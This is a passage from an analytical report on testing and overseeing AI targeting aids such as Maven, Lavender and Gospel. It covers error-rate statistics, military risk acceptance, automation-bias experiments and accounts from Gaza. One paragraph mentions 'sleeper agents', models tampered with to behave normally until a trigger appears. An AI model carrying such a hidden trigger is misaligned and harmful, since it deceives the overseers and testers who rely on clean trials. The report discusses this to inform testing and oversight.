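Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 in 100. Testers need about 3,000 such trials to show that it is below 1 in 1,000.

One failure does not ruin the test, but it makes the test longer:

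| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The analyst's own experience is much weaker evidence. If she checks all forty nominations thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, she can conclude only that the error rate is below about 7 percent, which would still allow nearly three bad entries a night. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is also not a strict standard for choosing targets. Over the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, it would mean 13 wrong targets if nobody caught the errors later.

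The bound of 3/*n* also depends on conditions that military tests rarely meet. Independence between trials is the easiest to overlook. Three thousand images may come from only 30 flights, each over one kind of terrain in one kind of weather. If the model tends to get a whole flight right or wrong, the test is closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound rises to about 10 percent.

The trials must also resemble the real work, including its rare and dangerous parts. If 1 in 100 test images shows a school, clinic or other protected building, 3,000 images contain about 30 of them. Even if the tool gets all 30 right, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 10 percent on these buildings, where errors matter most. Testers can collect many more images of schools, but they must decide in advance which rare cases to include.

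Finally, counting a tool's errors requires someone to know the right answer. This is easy on a test range, where the testers placed the tanks themselves, but hard for a building in enemy territory. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, a run with no noticed errors gives a bound of 6/*n* rather than 3/*n*, so the testers need 6,000 trials instead of 3,000 for the same bound.

### Why a result expires

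The calculation treats *p* as fixed for one tool doing one job. A new model has its own *p*. It may well be better on average, and a vendor's benchmark may show this, but it can fail on cases that the old model handled. Users who see the same interface might not notice that the old evidence no longer applies.

When a tool is used in a new theatre, its software stays the same but its inputs change. Launchers that stood out against desert may be hard to find among trees, and warehouses in one country may look like schools in another. Results from the old trials are still accurate for the old theatre, and testers may reasonably give them some weight where the two places are alike, but the trials no longer meet the requirement that they represent the task.

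An adapting enemy makes the calculation even less reliable, because the errors no longer occur at random. Once opponents learn what the model misses, they produce more of it, so a tool that fails on one image in 1,000 in a test may fail on most of the images that matter. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Three thousand clean trials without the trigger give no information about whether a model has been tampered with in this way.

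Once testers have 3,000 labelled cases, a computer can run every new version through them overnight at little cost and catch many of the faults that an update introduces. The set becomes less useful over time, though, because vendors learn to pass it and the cases become outdated as the war changes. It also tests only the model, so testing how well people and software work together requires real analysts and has to be repeated for each new version.

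### How the military accepts risk in ordinary equipment

Every weapon and vehicle has faults, and armed forces have an established way of deciding which ones to accept. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers identify each hazard and rate its severity and probability. Severity ranges from negligible to catastrophic, a category that includes any hazard that could kill. Probability ranges from frequent to improbable, which the standard suggests should mean less than one in a million over the life of the item. Together, the two ratings give a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

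Engineers then try to design the hazard out, add a safeguard, or warn and train the users, in that order of preference. A named official must accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk, in writing before anyone is exposed to it. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks. The executive in charge of a group of programmes must accept serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official must accept high risks. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree.

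The Army requires two more approvals. Before soldiers handle a system in a test or in training, the Army's test command issues a safety release, which lists the known hazards and the limits within which soldiers may use the system. Before the Army issues equipment widely, it needs a materiel release certifying that the item is safe, suitable for its purpose and possible to maintain. An item that falls short can get a conditional release, with written restrictions and a plan for fixing the fault. A commander with an urgent need can ask for equipment even earlier, and accepts the known risks.

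Although these procedures do not make equipment safe by themselves, they let a soldier who receives a vehicle under a conditional release find out, for example, that it must not cross slopes above a certain angle. A named person has signed to accept the risk, and someone has represented the interests of the people who will drive the vehicle.

### What carries over to software that keeps changing

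The standard's severity ratings are easy to apply to these tools. A wrong target nomination that leads to a strike can kill, so the hazard is catastrophic. However, engineers wrote the standard mainly with accidents in mind, and they may not be used to counting civilians killed by a bomb that worked correctly.

Probability is much harder to estimate, and MIL-STD-882E acknowledges this for software in general. Past failures of a truck axle are a reasonable guide to future ones, but a software function either contains a flaw or does not, and its record is little help in predicting how it will behave in conditions it has not met. The standard therefore considers how much control the software has over the hazard, and requires more thorough analysis and testing as that control increases.

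A targeting aid would probably count as having less control than an autonomous weapon, and so need less rigorous work, because a person reviews its recommendations before a strike. That is sensible if the person is an effective check. But if she clears a recommendation every few minutes and usually accepts it, the less rigorous work relies on a safeguard whose effectiveness nobody has measured.

An official who signs for a tool accepts the risk of a particular configuration. If the vendor changes the model, the prompts or a data feed every week, the official has signed for a system that no longer exists. Repeating the whole approval process every week is impractical, but if the old signature is simply left in place, no official has accepted the risk of the current version.

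As an intermediate arrangement, the official could approve a range of changes in advance, with tests that each new version must pass and a rule for when a change is large enough to need a fresh decision. American medical device regulators already allow manufacturers of AI products to agree such plans beforehand. A new button label would take effect immediately, while a different language model, a new region or a new class of target would require a fresh decision. Users would see each version's number and known weaknesses.

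The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended something similar for weapons in December 2025, when it made 13 recommendations on test policy. Later GAO slides summarise them as bringing testers in early, updating test plans repeatedly and making agreements with end users for continuing feedback. GAO recorded that the Pentagon accepted seven in full and five in part. It rejected the one that asked the Navy for agreements with end users, who are closest to the faults.

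### Legal review after an update

Lawyers face a similar problem when they review new weapons. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, also requires retesting when learning changes how a system operates.

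The directive does not cover decision aids, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, even though an aid can determine which buildings a commander considers. They recommend mandatory legal review of AI-DSS as a "means or method of warfare". One objection is that maps and spreadsheets also shape attacks but are not reviewed as weapons. It might be sensible to require review only for software that nominates targets, ranks them or estimates civilian harm.

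Systems inside that boundary would need more than one legal review. A lawyer who approved last year's version relied on engineers' evidence about what the system could distinguish and under what conditions. When an update makes that evidence unreliable, the legal conclusion loses its support, even if the law has not changed. It would make sense to reopen the legal review whenever an event reopens the risk acceptance. Nothing published requires American forces to do this for Maven.

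### The case for speed

American policy has moved towards faster updates. Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo on 9 January for the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). He argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding AI with "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system does what its operators intend.

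The memo directs the Pentagon's digital and AI office to get the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Its list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring rules. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements. Three days later Hegseth said the department would treat such barriers as operational risks, according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, its advice to contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice of suppliers to depend more on how fast they can update.

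There is a real argument for ordering people to use a tool before its failures are well known. Delay also harms people, because a headquarters without the tool goes on using a slower staff and older software, both of which make mistakes. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, for example, happened without AI. Models are also improving quickly, so a careful two-year test may end by approving something obsolete. Hegseth wants operators to try systems in the field and report back within days, which could expose faults that a laboratory would miss. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, believes the department has historically used too little AI.

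But the memo compares two risks without estimating either. To know that waiting is worse, the department would need the error rates of the new tool and the old method, which it would get by testing. The argument against waiting is strongest where seconds count and weakest where a target has been on file for weeks. The two risks also affect different people, since delay may harm soldiers while many of the errors harm civilians.

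The planned measurements will not fill this gap. Hegseth told the AI office to judge its efforts by usage and mission impact and to allocate future resources mainly on that basis. When commanders order people to use a tool, usage will be high whether or not the tool is accurate. Under the memo, exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI could also lose funding, and those are the ones that could show how well a staff performs without it.

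In March 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for software and benchmarks to evaluate newly released models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. The request covered whether people and AI together do better than either alone, which is the right question to ask about a decision aid. It also shows that two months after setting the 30-day target, the department was still looking for tools to test the models it would deploy.

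### Fewer people to do the checking

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had 94 staff at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

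Some sources also give larger percentages because they use different starting points. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) described a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025, but Hegseth's memo had allowed 45 civilian and military posts from the start.

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing, and others had merged or ended, so the cut in staff does not explain every removal. In February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Its remaining staff told auditors that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise, and they feared that the services might use the fast route to avoid tests. GAO (2026) concluded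 that the reductions limit the "depth and breadth" of oversight, but it did not confirm a case in which a faulty system reached troops because of the cuts.

Public information has shrunk as well. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to a protest letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). A defence official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The worry is plausible, since software can easily combine scattered facts. People with a Pentagon identity card can still open the reports, so most service members have kept access, but outside experts can no longer check the findings.

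None of these accounts names Maven, and the test office deals mainly with weapon programmes. The Responsible AI Division in the Pentagon's digital and AI office is closer to decision aids. The division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished in April. A council that brought the services together on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

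The division does not examine every system itself. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, says that individual services and agencies do most of the work, and counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department. The small central staff therefore matters most for common guidance and for problems that several services share. The department agreed to address the vacancies and give the council a charter, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

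### Section 1533

Congress has ordered a more systematic assessment. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires a team from across the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an archive of AI legislation, sets four deadlines:

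- 1 June 2026 to establish the team
- 1 January 2027 to name the organisations that will lead on particular uses of AI
- 1 June 2027 to finish the framework
- 1 January 2028 to assess every major AI system

Only the first date has passed, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met it. The act requires a briefing to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each step but does not require a public announcement. In July, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) treated that briefing as an opportunity for Congress to ask questions and did not report whether the team existed.

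Maven very probably counts as a major system. The definition covers deployed systems that have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or other departmental work, and are tied to information systems whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven passed 500 users long ago, so the law permits a delay of over a year between mass use and the required assessment. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that this timetable can keep up with new model releases. They also point out that the 500-user threshold could exclude powerful tools that small, secretive units use for consequential work.

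The law sets no minimum level of accuracy. A fixed number might soon be out of date, and a number suitable for image labels would make no sense for written summaries. But without a minimum, the Pentagon could complete every assessment on time, find a high error rate and keep ordering people to use the system. The law also does not require the Pentagon to give users the results.

Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists provisions of the act that deal with narrower dangers. One requires a security policy for military AI that addresses data poisoning. Another protects certain teams that attack systems during operational tests, who are among the few people whose job is to behave like an adapting enemy. These teams cannot be eliminated unless the defence secretary first gives Congress a certification.

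### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on AI for the whole defence organisation, in November 2024. It treats assurance, meaning justified confidence backed by evidence, as work that continues for as long as a system is in use. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess ethical risks alongside safety, security and legal ones, and refer the more serious cases to higher authority.

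For a user, the main difference from the American arrangement is that JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, including software that only advises, so it covers a targeting aid even when a person approves the strike. Britain has also joined Additional Protocol I, which gives its weapons reviews a basis in treaty law, although whether a decision aid is a means or method of warfare is still debatable there too.

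A directive's value depends on the evidence that project teams collect under it, and the ministry has published little about the error rates of particular targeting tools. British personnel may also work with software that others have tested. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and a British officer posted to an allied headquarters would probably use whatever that headquarters had approved. To find out how the current version performs in the region she is working on, she would have to ask the alliance, which would depend partly on Palantir for the answer.

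## How often does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Armed forces rely on human reviewers to catch the decision aid errors that testing missed. No published figure shows how often reviewers of Maven, or of any similar system, do so. Researchers have tested parts of the question, mostly on cadets, and the results vary with the task and with how easily people could check the advice themselves.

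### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking, either by accepting its output or by missing what it does not flag. If the analyst forwards an entry labelled "warehouse" although the image shows a playground beside the building, she makes an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice. If she overlooks a launcher because the software put no box around it, she makes an error of omission. Someone can later look up who approved the warehouse entry, but there is no entry for the missed launcher.

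*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian Army study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, gives two reasons why people rely too heavily on machines. A ready-made answer saves some mental effort. Relying on software can also spare people guilt, because an operator whose strike goes wrong can share the blame with the system and with the superiors who authorised it. Psychologists call this moral buffering.

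Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, can also kill people. It often develops after people see the machine err. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own.

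Better machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 200 entries has little reason to look hard at the next one.

### The West Point experiment

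In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers, to take part in an online experiment, and 236 completed it. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations and earned a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same experiment in 2022.

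Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. They first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds and something hid part of the aircraft. They could still see enough to work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but one of the three features was completely hidden in the five harder ones.

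In eight of the nine conditions, participants received advice after their first answer and could then change it. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, the researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. In the ninth condition, participants got no advice and could not revise their answer.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 20 of the 516 rounds with AI advice, or 3.9 percent. The public did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 percent. The totals of 516 and 1,592 include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues then looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and practice scores. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval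 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

By a rough estimate, cadets caught about 70 percent of the AI's errors, not 92 percent. "Following" here means changing an answer, so it leaves out cadets who had already chosen the wrong answer when the AI agreed with it. In the practice rounds, cadets were wrong 23 percent of the time and the public 48 percent. If both groups did about as well in the easier test rounds, cadets ended with the wrong answer in roughly 31 percent of the rounds with wrong advice (23 plus 8). The same calculation for the public gives a detection rate of about a third. Both estimates are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

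Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the advice was right in about half the rounds, so 44.4 percent of all rounds would be nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. People who were right 77 percent of the time unaided can hardly have rejected good advice that often. The count probably includes rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. They acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer with their measure.

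A sounder finding is that cadets switched more often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine hardly mattered to cadets.

It is still unclear why the cadets performed better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical model neither that knowledge nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice. The difference could also reflect West Point's selective admissions, the fact that less than half of the invited cadets took part, or the arrival of ChatGPT during the three years between the two surveys.

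The experiment probably overstates how often an analyst on a night shift would catch the machine's mistakes. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the analyst sees the yellow box and the label first. About half of the advice was wrong, which gives people a reason to stay alert, and no armed force would knowingly field a tool that bad. Each round lasted seconds and the whole session about 12 minutes, so nobody had time to become tired or bored. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission.

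### The nine-country forerunner

The public sample came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, those who knew a little to trust it too much, and those who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between.

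The results roughly fit that pattern. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a middling amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Participants were also about three and a half percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds, and less likely to switch if they had done well during practice.

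The curve is suggestive, but it describes switching, which is sensible when the advice is right. The models explain only about 2 percent of the variation in who switched, so a person's background in AI is a poor predictor of how they will behave. The expert end of the curve also includes very few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

### Other experiments with military users

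Dobos and colleagues found no effect of AI advice. In 2024 they showed 81 Australian officer cadets short video clips and asked them to act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In the clips, a stranger appeared with a rifle, a handgun, a phone or a camera. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some labels were wrong.

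Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether cadets chose correctly, but what the stranger carried had a large effect. In one set of clips, cadets were much less likely to choose correctly when he held a camera instead of a rifle. This means that some shot a person who posed no threat, and a correct label did not measurably help them.

The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may be why the cadets ignored them. The study could also have missed a moderate effect because its sample was small.

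Two other experiments found that advice influences cadets' decisions. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) describes one in which cadets played drone operators and weighed the presence of enemies against the risk to civilians. They worked without AI support in one block, with an AI that favoured attack in another, and with a cautious AI in a third. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

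In *Robots in the Moral Loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with an adviser, either a humanoid robot or a person. The cadets then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. About half moved towards the option their adviser recommended, whether the adviser was a robot or a person. When they then received the opposite recommendation, most of those cadets moved again, often back to where they had started. A reviewer who moves with the latest advice is a weak check on it, although a new argument may also give a cadet good reason to reconsider.

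The Australian result probably differs from these two because the tasks differed. The Australian cadets could see a rifle or a camera for themselves. How many civilian deaths a target is worth can't be seen on a screen, so the advice had more influence. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds fit this explanation, since people relied more on advice when they could see less of the aircraft. If this reading is right, reviewers depend most on the machine when they are least able to correct it.

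Evidence on language models is thinner. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports on a study that ran two focus groups on security decisions and found that language models can improve accuracy but can also lead to over-reliance and less independent thinking. Focus groups are small, and cybersecurity staff can often test an answer on a computer, which an analyst assessing a distant building cannot do.

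University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a comparison of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts. The comparison used the standards by which American intelligence agencies judge written analysis. The models did best on clear argument and relevance, but struggled to describe how credible a source was, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions. A reviewer would therefore get fluent text with few signs of where to look for mistakes. A related article published by the CIA (2026) argues that earlier technology mostly changed what analysts received, while generative AI also supplies hypotheses and narratives. A reviewer may then be checking a conclusion before she has formed her own.

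More senior officers have answered questions about trust, which is easier to measure than error detection. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more when it was precise, when humans kept some control and when there was outside, especially international, oversight. These conditions are sensible, but an officer who states them in a survey may still approve a bad nomination after a long shift.

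### How many errors get through

A simple formula shows how these findings bear on a headquarters. If a tool makes *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones, then

errors passed = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a tool proposes 1,000 targets in a day and 5 percent of them, or 50, are wrong. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong targets, 10 get through, and if they catch 20 percent, 40 do.

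Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts have 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations if they take no breaks and divide their time evenly. That is far longer than the seconds described in some disputed reports from Gaza. It may be enough time to compare a label with an image, but is probably too little to request a new image.

Now suppose that the vendor releases a better model that halves the error rate to 2.5 percent. The reviewers notice that it is usually right and relax, so they catch only half of the remaining mistakes. Of 25 bad nominations, an average of 12.5 reach the commander, up from 10 with the old model. The better model reduces that number only if reviewers still catch more than 60 percent of the mistakes.

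The number of recommendations matters as much as the error rate. If the headquarters uses its faster software to double the list to 2,000 with the same staff, reviewers have 7.2 minutes for each entry. Even if they still catch 80 percent of the 100 errors, they miss 20.

| Illustrative case | Wrong nominations | Detection rate | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nominations, 5% wrong, careful review | 50 | 0.8 | 10 |
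| The same, with hasty review | 50 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Error rate halved, reviewers relax | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Twice as many nominations, review as careful as before | 100 | 0.8 | 20 |

The formula leaves out algorithm aversion, which can lead reviewers to reject correct nominations. A reviewer who rejected every nomination would catch every error but be useless. If careful reviewers also reject 10 percent of the 950 correct nominations, they miss 95 real targets, some of which may be launchers about to fire on the reviewers' own side. Anyone who publishes a detection rate should therefore also publish the rate of wrong rejections.

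A headquarters could measure how well its reviewers detect errors by planting false entries and counting how many they catch. Counting rejections alone would not be enough, because a low count could mean either that the tool is accurate or that the staff are inattentive.

### When the reviewer and the machine share a source

The formula also makes review look more dependable than it is, because it implies that time and effort can raise *d*, which is not true for some errors.

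Suppose that an army stopped using a building as a barracks three years ago and a clinic has since moved in, but the database still lists it as a barracks. The software reads the database and nominates the building as a target. The analyst sees a large building with a courtyard, which fits a barracks as well as a clinic. She then looks up the address and finds the same outdated record that the software used. Even if she spent hours on the review, every check would confirm the mistake.

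Statisticians call such errors correlated, meaning that when one party is wrong the other tends to be wrong as well. Let *s* be the share of the tool's errors that come from a source the reviewer also relies on, and let *c* be the share of the other errors that she catches. Then

*d* = (1 − *s*) × *c*

Suppose 40 percent of the 50 errors in the example come from shared records, and reviewers catch none of those but 80 percent of the rest. They would then catch 48 percent of all the errors, and 26 would get through instead of 10. Even if they caught all the rest, 20 would still get through. If all the errors came from shared records, reviewers would catch none, however long the review took.

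Adding reviewers does not solve this either if they all rely on the same information. A lawyer who caught 80 percent of the errors the analyst missed would leave only 2 of the original 50, but to do that he would need information the analyst didn't have. If he reads the same entry and the same supporting reports, he will tend to make the same mistakes, and his approval will make others more confident without giving them an independent check. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, staff could consult several databases, but all of them had the old address.

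A decision aid can hide the overlap between reports, so four supporting reports may look like four pieces of evidence when three of them repeat the first. A careful analyst would normally trace each one to its origin, but the language models in the New Hampshire comparison were weak at describing where information came from and how far to trust it. Maven's single screen also makes it easier to forget that two entries come from the same source.

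The harder rounds at West Point resemble this problem. Participants could not see one feature of the aircraft, so they had no way to check the advice. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds when they counted automation bias. That was reasonable for measuring a mental habit, but it means their 8.3 percent figure applies only where participants could see the evidence.

To avoid repeating the machine's mistakes, the reviewer needs information that the machine did not use, such as a recent image, a report from someone who knows the town or another agency's list of clinics. Getting it may take hours, far more than the 14.4 minutes in the example.

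### What being ordered to use a tool might do

None of these experiments tested what happens when an organisation orders people to use a tool. Participants could not avoid seeing the advice, but none of the studies describes an order to follow it or a penalty for rejecting it. An analyst ordered to use Maven, by contrast, may have to justify her rejections to the commander who gave the order.

Personnel may rely more on a tool when they are ordered to use it. An order implies that someone senior has checked the tool, and the West Point cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested. An order also gives the user someone else to blame. The cadets in the drone experiment felt less responsible just from working alongside an AI, and an order would presumably strengthen that feeling. Lushenko adds that leaders set the norms for whether subordinates adopt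 AI, so some apparent trust may be a performance for colleagues and superiors.

Reviewers might also catch fewer mistakes after long use of a decision aid. A Just Security article about national security staff cites studies suggesting that steady reliance on AI may weaken the skills it replaces, including one in which endoscopists appeared to lose some of theirs. Analysts who must use an aid every day get little practice working without it, so their detection rate could fall over a year even if it was high in the first week. None of the experiments with cadets lasted long enough to show such a decline.

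Ordering personnel to use a tool could also make them resent it. Some might then look for its faults, which would make them better reviewers for a time. Others might reject its advice on principle, or stop caring and click through the queue without checking it. Which reaction is most common probably depends on the workload and on how commanders treat people who reject entries.

Kahn and colleagues write in their conclusion that if standard procedures told personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted, the results could be bad even if no individual suffered from automation bias. The fault would lie with the senior people who wrote the procedures. Kahn and colleagues suggest that laboratory experiments with teams could test this. A useful experiment would randomly assign some teams to use an aid, let others choose whether to use it, and require a third group to justify every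 departure from its advice.

### The case for the tools

People working without software also make mistakes. Cadets who had only just learned the task misidentified 23 percent of the aircraft in practice, even with a clear picture and unlimited time. Some of the Australian cadets fired at a man with a camera. People also get tired on night shifts, which software does not. No staff can look at all the imagery that satellites collect, so people miss things.

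Suppose that a staff without software would wrongly nominate 100 of every 1,000 targets, and that a tool would wrongly nominate 50. Even if reviewers caught none of the tool's mistakes, it would still produce half as many errors, so a supporter of decision aids could accept everything said about automation bias and still prefer the tool. Whether the tool is better depends on how often an unaided staff would be wrong on the same targets, which varies with the task and is seldom public. In the comparison that Bloomberg reported in 2024, soldiers identified objects more accurately than Maven did. Later models may have reversed that, and the software may already have been better at finding objects that nobody was looking for.

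Speed is the argument that commanders make most often. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that American forces in the war against Iran got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Dobos and colleagues describe optimists who think a force that can decide faster is more likely to keep its strikes lawful as war speeds up. This argument, like the one for fielding tools quickly, is stronger for air defence than for strikes on fixed buildings.

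*Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, an editorial introducing several studies, lists lighter workloads and more consistent decisions as benefits of autonomous systems, and loss of awareness, skill decay and misplaced trust as drawbacks. All of these can occur in the same human-machine team. Lushenko cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This may happen when a strong analyst abandons a correct judgment because the AI disagrees, or when a reviewer overrules a strong model for bad reasons.

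A tool that gathers the evidence for a target in ten minutes instead of two hours saves an analyst almost two hours. If she uses some of that time to find a source the software did not use, she can catch errors that neither she nor the machine would have caught before. But if her commander fills the time with more nominations, she has no more time for each one than the formula gives her.

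## What happened when AI-assisted targeting was used at scale in Gaza and Iran?

Israel's war in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran are the two best-documented cases in which armed forces used AI to help choose thousands of targets. In both, people involved have described being under pressure to check targets quickly. Most spoke anonymously, and neither government has confirmed their accounts.

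### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham that drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described two systems. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures for attack, and Lavender proposes people. Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely their data resemble those of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

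The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses Gospel and wrote in November 2023 that the system helped it produce targets quickly. The military disputes most of the account of Lavender.

The officers said that the military approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 percent correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. This estimate is rough. With a sample of 300, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent by chance alone, and staff could judge names only against the intelligence they had. The officers also said that the length of the list depended on the score at which a person counted as a militant. Lowering that score would add more doubtful cases, and the 90 percent rate would no longer apply.

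One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups do not have women in their fighting units. According to the officers, Lavender's mistakes included relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and police and civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled those of militants. Most of these people were probably men, so the check would have missed most of these errors.

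The officers also recalled superiors shouting at them to bring more targets. They said staff in effect had to treat Lavender's finding about a person as an order, and did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind it. If so, automation bias explains only part of what went wrong, since these officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong and passed the names on anyway because their superiors had decided to accept that rate.

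In its response, the military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The disagreement over review may be narrower than it looks, since the military described its rules and the officers described what they did during particular weeks. But the two sides contradict each other on whether software was identifying militants at all.

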